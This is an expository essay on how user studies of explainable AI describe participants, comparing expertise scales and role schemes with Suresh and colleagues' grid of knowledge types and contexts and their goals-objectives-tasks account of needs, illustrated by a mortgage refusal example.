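# A shared vocabulary of stakeholder knowledge and needs for user studies of AI explanations

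## Why user studies of explanations are hard to compare

Explainable AI research tries to help people understand why a model gave a particular output, or how the model works in general. This is needed because many models, especially deep neural networks, are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Explanation methods produce information about a model in a form people can use, and an interpretability system is the tool or interface that presents it. To find out whether the information helps, researchers run user studies, in which people work with the explanations and the researchers record their performance, behaviour or opinions. Hundreds of such studies now exist, but their results are hard to compare, largely because of how researchers describe the participants and what they needed.

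Even a single AI system has different kinds of stakeholders, meaning people who build, use or check the system or are affected by it. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a machine learning tool that supports treatment decisions. Physicians want to check its output against their clinical expectations and have to justify their recommendations to patients. Patients want some confidence that the recommendation is sound and may have to explain it to relatives. Nurses and other staff need to know how the decision was made where it affects the care they give. Developers monitor the tool's performance and look for improvements, but physicians and patients may notice errors on the ward that developers never see.

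### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the medical tool rates a patient as likely to return to hospital within a month. A feature importance explanation lists the inputs that most affected the prediction, perhaps with weights. It might show that two earlier admissions raised the estimate and good kidney function lowered it. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, produce such weights. An example-based explanation shows earlier patients with similar records who received the same prediction or a different one. A rule-based explanation states a condition under which the model predicts a high risk, such as "over 75 and admitted twice in the past year". A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the prediction, such as one fewer admission.

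An explanation is local when it concerns one output and global when it describes the model's behaviour as a whole. Feature importance is the most common type of explanation in user studies. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 papers that tested explanations with people. Of these, 44 used feature importance and 51 dealt only with local explanations.

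Whom an explanation helps depends on more than its format. The counterfactual about past admissions is accurate but of no practical use to a physician, who cannot undo an admission. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, report a similar point from a data scientist in health care, who said that physicians would rather know what they could change about a patient than have the prediction explained. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, define an explanation as information that the system provides and an interpretation as the understanding that somebody gains from it. A user study measures the interpretation, so its result depends on the participant as well as on the explanation method.

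### Three grades of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual way of classifying evaluations, which distinguishes three grades by who takes part and what they do.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researchers check whether the explanations led to better diagnoses or more errors caught. A shortened or partial version of the task still counts if domain experts do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

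*Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Because lay people can do it, studies are cheaper and can recruit many more participants. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In other tasks, they choose the better of two explanations or say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

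*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of features an explanation uses, and scores the method on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model or property in question. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

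Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes the scheme as the influence behind current classifications and reports that evaluation without people still dominates. His example of the human-grounded grade is a survey that Zofia Frackowiak ran for a master's thesis. A neural network classified photographs of well-known animals, and 148 respondents picked the best of up to six explanations for each photograph without knowing which method had produced which. ProtoPNet won with 1,045 points, ahead of ACE with 763 and RISE with 643. But respondents who had worked with explanation methods before leaned more strongly towards ProtoPNet, while those without this experience preferred ACE. Stefanowski gives no figures for the split, so it may be small, but if Frackowiak had not asked about experience, the results would have shown only the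 overall winner.

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to combine the results of many evaluations in a large matrix, with a row for each real-world task, a column for each explanation method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. Statistical analysis could then reveal which underlying factors make different tasks call for similar explanations, and so predict which method would suit a new task. For example, one cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors in the United States identify pneumonia patients under 30. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that filling the matrix would be expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application. The matrix also has no separate place for the user. The doctors are part of the row's description, and if nurses did the same job with the same tree, it is unclear whether their result would belong in the same cell. Doshi-Velez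 and Kim do list the user's expertise among the factors that might matter, but the three grades record little about it beyond whether the user is a domain expert or a lay person.

Researchers use the term "application-grounded" differently. Kim and colleagues apply it to studies whose participants are the intended users, who may be lay people, such as social media users trying out a fake news detector. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 65 user studies, reserves the term for studies with domain experts. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether a study's participants were lay people or domain experts.

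### Sorting people by expertise

Researchers who wanted to describe participants in more detail have mostly taken one of two approaches. The first is to place people on a scale of expertise, usually in machine learning, from novice to expert. Mohseni and colleagues (2021) distinguish AI novices, who use AI products but know little about machine learning; data experts, who use machine learning for analysis or research; and AI experts, who design the models. Researchers then infer people's needs from their level of expertise, so novices get teaching tools and reassurance about trust and privacy, and experts get tools for debugging.

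Mangold and colleagues applied these labels to their 65 papers and found that 56 tested their systems only on AI novices. That group includes both households with smart-home devices and doctors and nurses using diagnostic software, because none of them build models or use them to analyse data. The label therefore does little to distinguish the papers. The needs attached to it are also doubtful. Mangold and colleagues derive design goals for each group from the studies they reviewed. For novices, the goals are responsible use, acceptance and usability, while task performance is listed under data experts. A physician who has never trained a model therefore counts as a novice, and performance is not among the main goals for that group, although the physician presumably cares most about an accurate diagnosis.

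Some schemes add a second scale for knowledge of the subject matter, which would separate the physician from the householder. Suresh and colleagues think this is still too coarse. To use a linear scale, we must already know what skilled performance looks like in each area. Such a scale measures what people have studied, but not what they have picked up by living with an illness or working in a particular hospital. Two separate scales also don't capture how knowledge carries over from one field to another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians with no training in AI, who would score as beginners on a scale of AI expertise, drew on their experience with other medical technology. They understood that a model's output would be imperfect, and they could propose cases on which to test it.

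### Sorting people by role

The other way is to ask what role a person plays in relation to the system. Tomsett and colleagues define six roles and apply them to several scenarios, including a tool that advises clinicians on diagnosis and treatment.

| Role | Definition | In the clinical scenario | What the person is assumed to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Build or own the system | Software company, collaborating clinicians | To understand the system well enough to improve it |
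| Operators | Enter the inputs and receive the outputs | Medical professionals | To ask the system the right question and pass on useful information |
| Executors | Make the decision that the system informs | Medical professionals, the patient | To decide well |
| Decision subjects | Live with the effects of the decision | The patient | To know the reason, and perhaps challenge the decision |
| Data subjects | Supplied personal data for training | Other patients, participants in earlier research | To protect their privacy and know how their data affects outputs |
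| Examiners | Audit or investigate the system | A professional medical authority | To test the system and reconstruct past decisions |

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and arrived at a shorter list of three roles. Model builders design and test the model. Model breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, check it from outside and tell the builders what to fix. Model consumers are the intended users of the model's information and decisions.

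Stakeholder roles are useful for exposing conflicts of interest but less useful for describing participants in a user study. Tomsett and colleagues note that a loan applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may fear that an applicant who understands the model too well could game it. However, "consumer" can mean a doctor or a patient, and Suresh and colleagues point out that the two probably need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. Every consumer that Hong and colleagues name is a professional, such as a bank representative or a biologist, but their definition is broad enough to include patients. Physicians are on their list twice, as breakers when they help develop a product and as consumers when they use one.

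Tomsett and colleagues had the same problem with their own scheme. They could not agree on who the executor is in the clinical scenario. The doctor chooses among treatments on the system's advice and would be accountable for the choice, but the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child, makes the final decision. The executor label may therefore cover both a cardiologist and the father of a sick child, and the scheme assigns needs by label. Tomsett and colleagues say that executors need explanations of outputs but are unlikely to gain much from transparency, meaning information about the model's internal workings and training data, unless they also operate the system. For decision subjects, transparency may matter in some scenarios. A patient who wonders whether the training data included people like her might therefore need the answer if she is classed as a decision subject, but would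 have little use for it if she is classed as an executor.

The deeper fault is that these schemes infer a person's needs from their role. Most of them assign debugging to the system's creators. But an auditor with no background in machine learning may want to inspect single predictions as closely as any engineer, and ward staff are often the first to notice when a model goes wrong. A researcher who infers needs from roles will give the debugging task only to engineers, so the study won't show whether a nurse could have found the error with the same explanation. Tomsett and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both say that one person can hold several roles. That accounts for a physician who is both breaker and consumer, but not for someone whose needs change within a single role, such as a user who has got used to the model after a year and no longer wants the explanations that were useful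 in the first week.

### What surveys of the field have found

Estimates of how often researchers test explanations on people vary. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of scholarly literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. Suh and colleagues reviewed these, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 included a human study of some kind. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the total.

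The figure is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues did not review the other 18,001 papers for human studies, and their search terms paired "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview", but not with "study". The search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" and used none of the other phrases. In *Position*, a paper that calls for better user studies, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers that contain one, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues observe that a tenfold error would still leave the share at 7%, and they cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five had tested with users. So the true share could be several times higher than their title suggests and still be low.

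Weaknesses in the design and reporting of existing user studies make their results hard to compare. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not say how many people took part. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise, education or workplace, or whether participants had a connection to the authors. Many recruited college students, who are questionable substitutes for intended users such as doctors or pilots. Some had only two or three domain experts. The tasks could also be too simple, and many papers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable.

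Pičulin and colleagues found similar faults on a larger scale. Most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed cannot be reproduced from what was reported, include no discussion of limitations, or lack a baseline or a placebo explanation. Most also use participants and settings that bear little resemblance to the real ones. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no real information about the model's decision. Comparing against one matters because people may like being given a reason, whatever the reason is. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that is not obviously false will raise satisfaction when the comparison group gets none. If that is right, a result from a study that compared a method with no explanation is not comparable to one from a study that compared a method with a serious rival, even if both papers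 report higher satisfaction.

Kim and colleagues counted 30 different properties that researchers had measured across the 73 papers they reviewed, from trust in the system to the compactness of the explanation. Only 19 of the papers (26%) used an evaluation framework, such as a standard questionnaire, that at least one other paper in the sample also used. The rest made up their own measures or adapted them from a source that appeared only once. Even studies that shared a framework did not always use the same measure. Four studies adopted a nine-item, three-point scale for satisfaction with explanations, but two of them used eight items with five answer points, one used five items with seven points, and the last did not report which items or points it used.

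The participants in the review varied as much as the questionnaires. The 73 papers report 77 user studies, and in 33 of these (43%) the participants were lay people for whom the system was not intended, mostly recruited online. Another 26 studies tested professionals who would use the system in their work, and 18 tested lay people who were its intended users. The studies with professionals averaged 24 participants, compared with 165 in the studies with unintended users, so the more relevant studies tend to give less precise results. Kim and colleagues excluded robots, chatbots and systems that work on images, and their search terms favoured papers about trust and understanding. The percentages therefore describe only part of the field, though there is no obvious reason to expect the rest to be more uniform.

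Better reporting would fix some of this. An author can state the number of participants or print the full questionnaire without any new theory. Describing the participants is harder because it is not clear which details to report. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests years of experience and certificates as indicators of expertise, but acknowledges that they may not reflect what a person really knows. Two teams might also test the same feature importance display for the medical tool on "end users", one with cardiologists who decide whether to accept a prediction, the other with patients who decide whether to question one. If the display helps only the cardiologists, the cause could be the difference in medical knowledge or in what each group was trying to do, and the label "end users" doesn't specify either.

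Suresh and colleagues propose dropping such labels and describing what stakeholders know separately from what they need. They describe knowledge by its kind and the context it belongs to, and they divide needs into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and single tasks. A person with any kind of knowledge may have any of these needs.

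## Describing what a stakeholder knows

Suresh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge and three contexts the knowledge can be about, which make a grid of nine cells.

*Formal knowledge* is an understanding of theory that can be set down in textbooks and diagrams, and people gain it through long education. *Instrumental knowledge* is the ability to apply theory with tools, which people learn from demonstrations and practice. *Personal knowledge* exists only in people and is hard to write down. People gain it by taking part in an activity or a community. It includes memories of particular events, a sense of how one tends to react, and values shared with a culture. A machine learning engineer may have plenty of personal knowledge, so it isn't the same as lay knowledge.

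The *machine learning* context covers what people need to know to research, build, operate or deploy models. The *data domain* is the subject the data describe, and covers what people need to know to collect, organise, analyse and communicate those data. The *milieu* is the setting in which people encounter the system, including the physical place, such as a bank or a courthouse, and the wider social conditions. One such condition, redlining, recurs in the examples. It is the practice of refusing mortgages to whole districts, which in the United States were mainly Black.

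| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of model architectures and training | Familiarity with toolkits and ready-made models | Tricks of the trade, such as which settings tend to work |
| Data domain | Theory of symptoms and treatments | The working skills of a clinician or an internal financial auditor | Memories of similar cases |
| Milieu | Theories about redlining or mass incarceration | Familiarity with everyday AI products, such as virtual assistants | Values, attitudes and cultural knowledge |

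### Where the categories come from

Suresh and colleagues developed the grid from two bodies of literature. They began with research on interpretability, extracting passages that described users and what those users wanted. Then they read more widely, in research on expertise and teaching, critical theory, law, and participatory action research, in which the people affected by a problem help to investigate it. To connect the two, they used open coding (labeling passages without a fixed list of labels) and affinity diagramming (clustering the labels to find recurring groups). They also wrote memos on the analysis, and all four of them met for an hour every week. Another team might have grouped the same passages differently.

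The three kinds of knowledge are adapted from two earlier accounts of expertise. *Expertise* (Fleck, 1998) separates formal knowledge from several less formal kinds, including tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. *Knowledge, working practices, and learning* (Eraut, 2010) describes how professionals learn through their work, and defines personal knowledge as whatever people bring to a situation that enables them to "think, interact and perform".

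That definition is much broader than the one in the grid. In *The Significance of Workplace Learning for Individuals, Groups and Organisations*, Eraut and Hirsh (2007) say it includes codified knowledge in the form the person uses, skills, an understanding of people and situations, memories of cases, practical wisdom, self-knowledge, attitudes, values and emotions. A physician's knowledge of pharmacology and her skill with an ultrasound probe are therefore both personal knowledge in Eraut's sense. Suresh and colleagues classify the pharmacology as formal knowledge and the ultrasound skill as instrumental knowledge, and use "personal" for what remains.

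Eraut kept the parts together because he holds that personal knowledge can be seen only in whole performances, each of which draws on several kinds of knowledge at once. If that is right, a researcher who watches a loan officer overrule a model can't tell which cell of the grid the officer was using. The grid can still describe what participants bring to a study. But to find out which kind of knowledge affected the outcome, the researcher would have to compare groups that differ in only one cell, and such groups may be hard to find.

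Eraut and Hirsh also argue that even codified knowledge is partly personal, because what a concept means to someone depends on the situations in which they have met and used it. For example, a data scientist may have studied default risk as a quantity to estimate, and a loan officer may have studied it as a reason to refuse customers. Both would fall in the same cell even though they understand the concept differently.

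According to Eraut and Hirsh, people who are asked about their learning tend to think of classrooms and teachers and overlook much of what they have picked up at work or at home. A background questionnaire that asks participants what they have learned will therefore probably record their formal knowledge but very little of their personal knowledge, even if they have decades of experience. Suresh and colleagues concede that personal knowledge may be harder for experimenters to observe and say that ways of eliciting it are under-explored.

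### Four people and one refused mortgage

Suppose a bank uses a model to score mortgage applications and has refused an applicant from a district that lenders once redlined. Suresh and colleagues mention such an applicant as an example. The other three people below and all the details are invented.

| Knowledge | Data scientist | Loan officer | Applicant | Housing activist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
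| Machine learning, formal | Degree in statistics and machine learning | None | None | None |
| Machine learning, instrumental | Builds models with standard toolkits | Operates the scoring tool | None | None |
| Machine learning, personal | A feel for which settings make training fail | A sense of which scores look odd | None | None |
| Data domain, formal | A short course on credit risk | Training in credit assessment and lending rules | None | Has studied fair-lending law |
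| Data domain, instrumental | Can query the loan database | Checks payslips and credit reports | Keeps the household accounts | Compares published lending figures by district |
| Data domain, personal | None | Remembers borrowers who repaid against expectations | Knows why her income fell last year | Remembers refusals that families brought to her |
| Milieu, formal | None | None | None | Has studied the history of redlining |
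| Milieu, instrumental | Uses many AI products | Knows how the branch handles complaints | Uses a virtual assistant | Knows how to bring a case to a regulator |
| Milieu, personal | Grew up where mortgages were easy to get | Feels the pressure of lending targets | Her parents were refused a mortgage in the same street | Shares the district's distrust of banks |

The bank explains the refusal by saying that the applicant's income and postcode lowered her score the most, and that she would have got the loan if she had earned $3,000 more. The data scientist knows how the explanation method arrived at the two factors, and that a large weight on the postcode doesn't mean that living there causes people to default. But he has never studied redlining, so he may see the postcode as just another useful input. The loan officer can check the income against payslips and remembers customers from the same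 streets who repaid their loans.

The applicant knows that the income on record comes from a year when she took unpaid leave to look after her father. The other three could not have learned this from the explanation. The activist knows that a postcode can be a proxy for race where lenders once treated districts differently according to their residents' race. She will want the refusal rates for the whole district, which an explanation of one decision does not contain.

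On a scale of machine learning expertise, the loan officer, the applicant and the activist are all non-experts. A second scale for knowledge of lending would separate the loan officer from the other two, and perhaps the activist as well if the researcher also asked about law. But a study that recruits "members of the public" would probably still group the activist with the applicant. Suppose that three in four activists, but only one in four applicants, notice that the postcode may stand in for race. A study with 40 of each would report that 50% of non-experts noticed the problem. A second study, with 8 activists and 72 applicants, would report 30% for the same explanation. The results would seem to contradict each other, and readers could not tell from either paper that the two studies had different proportions of activists and applicants.

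The label "expert" causes a similar problem. The data scientist has the most formal knowledge of machine learning and the least knowledge of the district. If a study tests only data scientists and finds that they overlook the postcode, the reason could be a poor explanation or the participants' limited knowledge of the milieu. With a profile that covers all nine cells, researchers can at least see the second possibility.

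Suresh and colleagues conclude from cases like this that an explanation of a loan decision is incomplete if it mentions only the model and the data, and that it should also say how the disparities in the data came about, for example through redlining or former offenders' difficulty finding work. They compare this with news graphics, where annotations give readers the background to a chart. The comparison is plausible, but they don't test it, and the four people would presumably differ in how much they gained. The activist already knows the history, and the data scientist might learn the most from it. Suresh and colleagues also object to the sentence about the $3,000 because it puts the burden on the applicant to change and doesn't alert her to possible discrimination.

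The profiles describe four individuals, and other people with the same titles could have quite different profiles. Another applicant, for example, might be a retired actuary. A researcher who fills in the grid from job titles alone is back to listing roles.

### The test on 58 papers

Suresh and colleagues checked whether the grid could describe existing work by applying it to 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users. They found the papers through keyword searches, citations and the bibliographies of two earlier surveys. They left out papers that introduced a technique without discussing its users, and papers that mentioned users only in passing. At least two of the authors coded each paper, and when the coders disagreed they talked until they reached agreement. A paper could count in more than one cell. The numbers of papers were as follows:

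| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 15 | 23 | 2 |
| Data domain | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| Milieu | 4 | 10 | 13 |

The counts add up to 115, or about two cells per paper. Each of the nine cells has at least two papers, and the three largest all involve technical or professional expertise. Only four papers include formal knowledge of the milieu, which the coders found in mentions of ethicists, ethics committees and students of information policy. Suresh and colleagues see this as a gap, since such people are likely to understand the social conditions in which a system operates. The smallest cell, personal knowledge of machine learning, has two papers that mention researchers' intuitions, one about how a network looks and the other about what makes an explanation good.

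These numbers show whom the papers discuss, not who took part in experiments. The 58 papers include conceptual frameworks and interview studies as well as evaluations. A paper that lists ethicists as possible users of explanations counts the same as one that tested something on them.

The result is fair evidence of coverage, but weaker than it looks. The grid was bound to fit some of the 58 papers because it was built partly from passages in them, including the role schemes of Tomsett and colleagues and Hong and colleagues. Suresh and colleagues did go beyond that initial set, but they don't report the results for the new papers separately. The exclusions also favoured papers that discussed users. Where an included paper didn't specify a kind of knowledge and its context, no vocabulary could supply them, and Suresh and colleagues marked the code as "undetermined" in an interactive figure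 of the results.

The exercise also doesn't show whether other people would use the grid in the same way. The coders had invented the categories themselves, and they give no figure for how often they agreed before discussion. In a proper test, researchers outside the team would code the same papers separately, using written definitions, and their agreement would be calculated. Agreement matters for comparing user studies because if one team files an experience under the data domain and another files the same experience under the milieu, participants who share that experience will appear to differ.

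The coding also did not relate the cells to any outcome, so we can't tell from it whether two people with the same profile will understand an explanation equally well, or whether the nine cells predict results better than "expert" and "non-expert" do. Suresh and colleagues call the framework's value for comparing evaluations speculative.

### Where the boundaries blur

Independent coders might disagree, for example, about where to place loan applicants. The published coding puts them under personal knowledge of the milieu, but it puts patients, clients and "decision subjects" in general under personal knowledge of the data domain, and a loan applicant is a decision subject. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They explain that finance is part of everyday life, so applicants learn to deal with banks as members of society, whereas patients learn about a particular illness and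 relate it to their own symptoms. But the applicant in the mortgage case knows her own income as well as a patient knows her symptoms.

Classifying each piece of knowledge would be more consistent than classifying each person. The data domain, by definition, covers what someone needs to know to collect or analyse the data. The applicant's unpaid leave belongs there because it changes how the income figure should be read. Her parents' refusal belongs to the milieu because it affects how she regards the bank but does not correct anything in her record. Some facts will still belong to both. The activist's knowledge of the old redlining boundaries is social history, but an analyst would also need it to interpret the postcode.

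The line between machine learning and the other contexts is no clearer. The coders placed some passages about users' mental models of the AI system, meaning their beliefs about how it behaves, under personal knowledge of the data domain. Because those beliefs are about the model, the definitions would seem to put them under machine learning. The coders also counted researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation as knowledge of machine learning, but counted users' preconceptions about what makes an explanation useful, which are nearly the same in content, as knowledge of the data domain. They seem to have classified beliefs by who held them rather than by what they were about.

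The loan officer's two years with the scoring tool could be classified in three ways. They could go under the machine learning context, whose definition includes operating a model and where the coders put medical experts' familiarity with computer-aided diagnosis. They could also go under instrumental knowledge of the data domain, where the coders put "operators", or under the milieu, which includes familiarity with AI products in daily life. A team that wants to compare its participants with another study's would be safer reporting the plain fact ("had used the scoring tool for two years") alongside the cell.

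Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that two of the categories, "personal" and "milieu", are broad. Fleck also names informal, contingent and meta-knowledge, and Eraut distinguishes cultural from tacit knowledge and asks how far people have codified either. All of these go into "personal", because Suresh and colleagues didn't find enough evidence in the interpretability literature to separate them. "Milieu" likewise combines physical, social and cultural surroundings. They expect that both categories may eventually have the same problem they found in older schemes, which grouped together things that vary independently.

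This has arguably happened already. One of their own examples is a person who has closely followed press reports that recommendation algorithms radicalise people, which they describe as rich personal knowledge of the milieu. But newspaper articles are text, and reading about an event is different from living through it. The example doesn't count as formal knowledge because it involves no long education, or as instrumental knowledge because it involves no tools, so it ends up as personal knowledge by elimination. The applicant's memory of her parents' refusal belongs in the same cell, yet an explanation that mentioned redlining might confirm what the newspaper reader believes and distress the applicant. The breadth also affects how we should read the test on 58 papers, since a scheme with two such broad categories can place almost any user.

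Some knowledge is hard to categorize. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* describes the ability to talk expertly about a practice without being able to carry it out, which people acquire by spending time among practitioners and learning their language. After years of meetings with bankers, the housing activist may be able to discuss credit assessment as fluently as the loan officer, although she has never assessed an application. Her knowledge is hard to categorize because she didn't learn it from textbooks and can't put it into practice. It could matter a great deal in a user study, because she would understand technical terms in an explanation that another participant without lending experience would not.

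The grid also doesn't show how much of each kind of knowledge a person has. A loan officer in her first month and one with twenty years of experience both have instrumental knowledge of lending. Suresh and colleagues deliberately avoided linear scales because such scales reduce different kinds of expertise to a single quantity. That is a reason not to use one scale for everything, but it doesn't rule out recording the amount of each kind of knowledge. Without this information, two studies could report the same cells for participants who would perform very differently. How to measure the amounts, by tests or by self-ratings, is a separate problem.

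### Expertise as a status

Someone may know a great deal and still not count as an expert. Hartelius argues in *The Rhetoric of Expertise* that expertise depends on both skill and a struggle over who owns a subject and who may speak on it, and that people who persuade the public that they are experts gain credibility and power. Suresh and colleagues cite this argument to explain a limitation of their framework, which is that it describes only what people know.

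In the mortgage case, the loan officer and the activist might both say that the postcode is a proxy for race, and the bank would probably take the officer more seriously. Status also affects how people receive explanations. The applicant may hear the reasons for her refusal from the loan officer rather than read them on a screen, and her view of the bank will then affect her view of the explanation. Two studies could recruit people with identical profiles and get different results because a bank employee presented the explanation in one and a university researcher in the other.

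Mehlenbacher, who builds on Hartelius's work, agrees that people gain expert status partly by negotiating with an audience, but maintains that the capacities behind it are real. Eraut and Hirsh separate the two by using *capability* for what a person brings to a situation and *competence* for being able to do a job to the standard that others expect. Competence therefore involves a social judgement, which can change with the setting and the person's reputation. The grid describes capability. A study could record status separately where it might matter, for instance by noting who presented the explanation and who can overrule the model.

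The three kinds of knowledge don't carry equal status. Suresh and colleagues call personal knowledge as important as formal knowledge, but they quote Fleck's observation that formal knowledge gives people status, and with it some power, inside organisations. If a study puts the data scientist and the applicant in the same discussion group, the applicant may keep quiet about her unpaid leave because the data scientist sounds sure of the numbers. The researchers would then conclude that applicants have little to contribute.

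### Simpler schemes

Filling in nine cells for every participant is a lot of work, so a researcher may want to know what using fewer would lose. The simplest alternative is to contrast professional with lay knowledge. *Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens’ Insights and Non-Knowledge* lists the usual contrasts between scientific and experience-based knowledge: training versus experience, explicit versus tacit, credentialed versus non-credentialed, and propositional knowledge versus know-how.

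Real people don't fit neatly into two labels. The data scientist has an expert's credentials, but his sense of which settings make training fail is tacit and comes from experience. The activist counts as a lay person at the bank, yet her knowledge of redlining comes from systematic study. Using only those labels, a researcher would have to ignore part of what each of them knows. The grid lets the researcher record both formal and personal knowledge for each person, along with what each piece of knowledge is about.

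Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* offers a stronger alternative. It divides users' knowledge by subject into *domain knowledge* (the field in which they work, such as medicine or teaching), *analysis knowledge* (statistics and methods of data analysis) and *AI knowledge* (how models and explanation methods work). A researcher can report all three in a sentence, and most readers will understand the terms.

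Ziadeh and Knoche then link each kind of knowledge to preferences. Domain experts can often decide from the raw data, so they rely less on explanations of single outputs and care more about how the model works overall. People with analysis knowledge have settled ways of working and want to choose the statistical methods themselves and have the AI system carry them out. AI experts ask for details of training and test performance. These generalisations come from the studies in the survey and may well hold for many users. But using them means inferring what people need from what they know, which Suresh and colleagues set out to avoid. For example, a loan officer who has to justify a refusal to the applicant needs an explanation of that single output, even if she could have decided well from the raw data.

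The three kinds also omit lived experience and knowledge of the setting. The data scientist would have AI and analysis knowledge, the loan officer domain knowledge, and the activist some analysis knowledge and perhaps some domain knowledge. The applicant would have none of the three, so she would be described in the same way as an online worker who had never applied for a mortgage. In Ziadeh and Knoche's table of studies, the column for user expertise is blank for nearly half of the entries. But their survey covers people who analyse data to make decisions about others, such as clinicians and teachers, so applicants and patients were outside its scope. The missing categories may matter little in a study of loan officers, although an officer's memory of past borrowers would still go unrecorded.

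Ziadeh and Knoche's scheme is more precise than that of Suresh and colleagues, who include both data analysis and the subject the data describe in the data domain. A statistician who knows nothing about lending and a loan officer who has never run a regression could both have instrumental knowledge of that domain. Looking at a chart of feature weights, the statistician might see that two of the inputs overlap, while the loan officer might see that one of them makes no sense for a self-employed customer. A study that uses the grid to describe such participants should list their statistical training separately.

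## Describing what a stakeholder needs

The loan officer may want an explanation to help her decide whether to follow the score, tell the applicant why the bank refused, or report that the tool has misread a payslip. Each purpose calls for a different explanation even though her knowledge is the same, so a researcher can't infer her needs from a full profile of what she knows. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe needs separately from knowledge, on the three levels of goals, objectives and tasks.

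### Goals, objectives and tasks

The two goals are understanding the model and building trust in it. Suresh and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach either goal directly, or any explanation method to deliver it. People come to understand a model by using it repeatedly. They may trust it more as they understand it better, or because they trust the regulations and standards that govern it. Understanding can also reduce trust, for instance if the loan officer discovers that the tool ignores overdrafts.

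The seven objectives are closer to the reasons people would give for wanting an explanation. The last column shows how many of the 58 papers that Suresh and colleagues coded mention each objective.

| Objective | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve a model | Company staff look for places where the model's logic conflicts with their expectations | 21 |
| Comply with rules | An internal team checks a system against the company's own standards | 17 |
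| Act on an output | A doctor decides how much weight to give a suggested diagnosis | 13 |
| Justify an action | A bank gives a customer reasons for a decision that a model influenced | 21 |
| Learn how one's data is used | A person finds out which of their records a company uses, and what may follow | 6 |
| Learn about a domain | A team studies a model of surgeons' performance to see what makes surgeons good | 10 |
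| Contest a decision | An applicant, or an activist on her behalf, challenges a refusal | 7 |

The five tasks are things a person can do with an explanation. The middle column lists the objectives that each task is useful for, according to Suresh and colleagues.

| Task | Objectives it serves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one prediction's reliability | Act on an output, contest a decision | 5 |
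| Detect mistaken or discriminatory behaviour | Debug or improve, comply with rules, act on an output, contest a decision | 8 |
| See what information is used | Justify an action, learn how one's data is used | 6 |
| See how factors influence the output | Learn about a domain, comply with rules | 11 |
| Know strengths and limits | Act on an output, debug or improve | 5 |

To see what information is used, a person needs to know everything the model takes into account, perhaps grouped under headings such as "patient history". Seeing how factors influence the output may require only the few most important factors, but the person has to know what difference each one makes.

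Each task serves several objectives, and most objectives need several tasks. A doctor who acts on a prediction may have to judge whether it is reliable, check it for bias and know where the model tends to fail. Tasks can also build on one another. To improve a model, someone might judge many individual predictions, learn from them where the model is weak, and collect more data on those cases. Because tasks and objectives don't match one to one, readers can't infer one from the other, so a study has to report both.

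### Why needs are separate from knowledge

Suppose another bank refuses the data scientist a mortgage. He now wants to contest a decision, as the applicant does, although he knows far more about machine learning. The applicant may want to help other people as well as win her own appeal. If she tells the bank that it recorded her income from an unusual year, so that it can correct the same error for others, she is helping to debug the model. A scheme that derives needs from expertise or role would have trouble describing what either of them needs.

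The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes a similar distinction. According to its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*, the context affects which type of explanation to give, while the recipient's knowledge of the subject affects how much detail and what language to use. The guidance still lists its audiences by role, as staff, people affected by a decision, and auditors.

Knowledge and needs may well go together in practice, since engineers presumably debug models more often than patients do. A study that records the two separately can measure how strong the link is. Suresh and colleagues sketch when each objective tends to arise, from development through to downstream impact. They keep the order loose because people associate particular stages with particular roles, and they are wary of accidentally bringing back the old categories.

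What people know also limits which needs they can express. An applicant who doesn't know that a postcode can stand in for race is unlikely to ask for a check on discrimination, even if she would benefit from one. Researchers who ask participants what they need should therefore expect an incomplete answer.

### Which needs the literature covers

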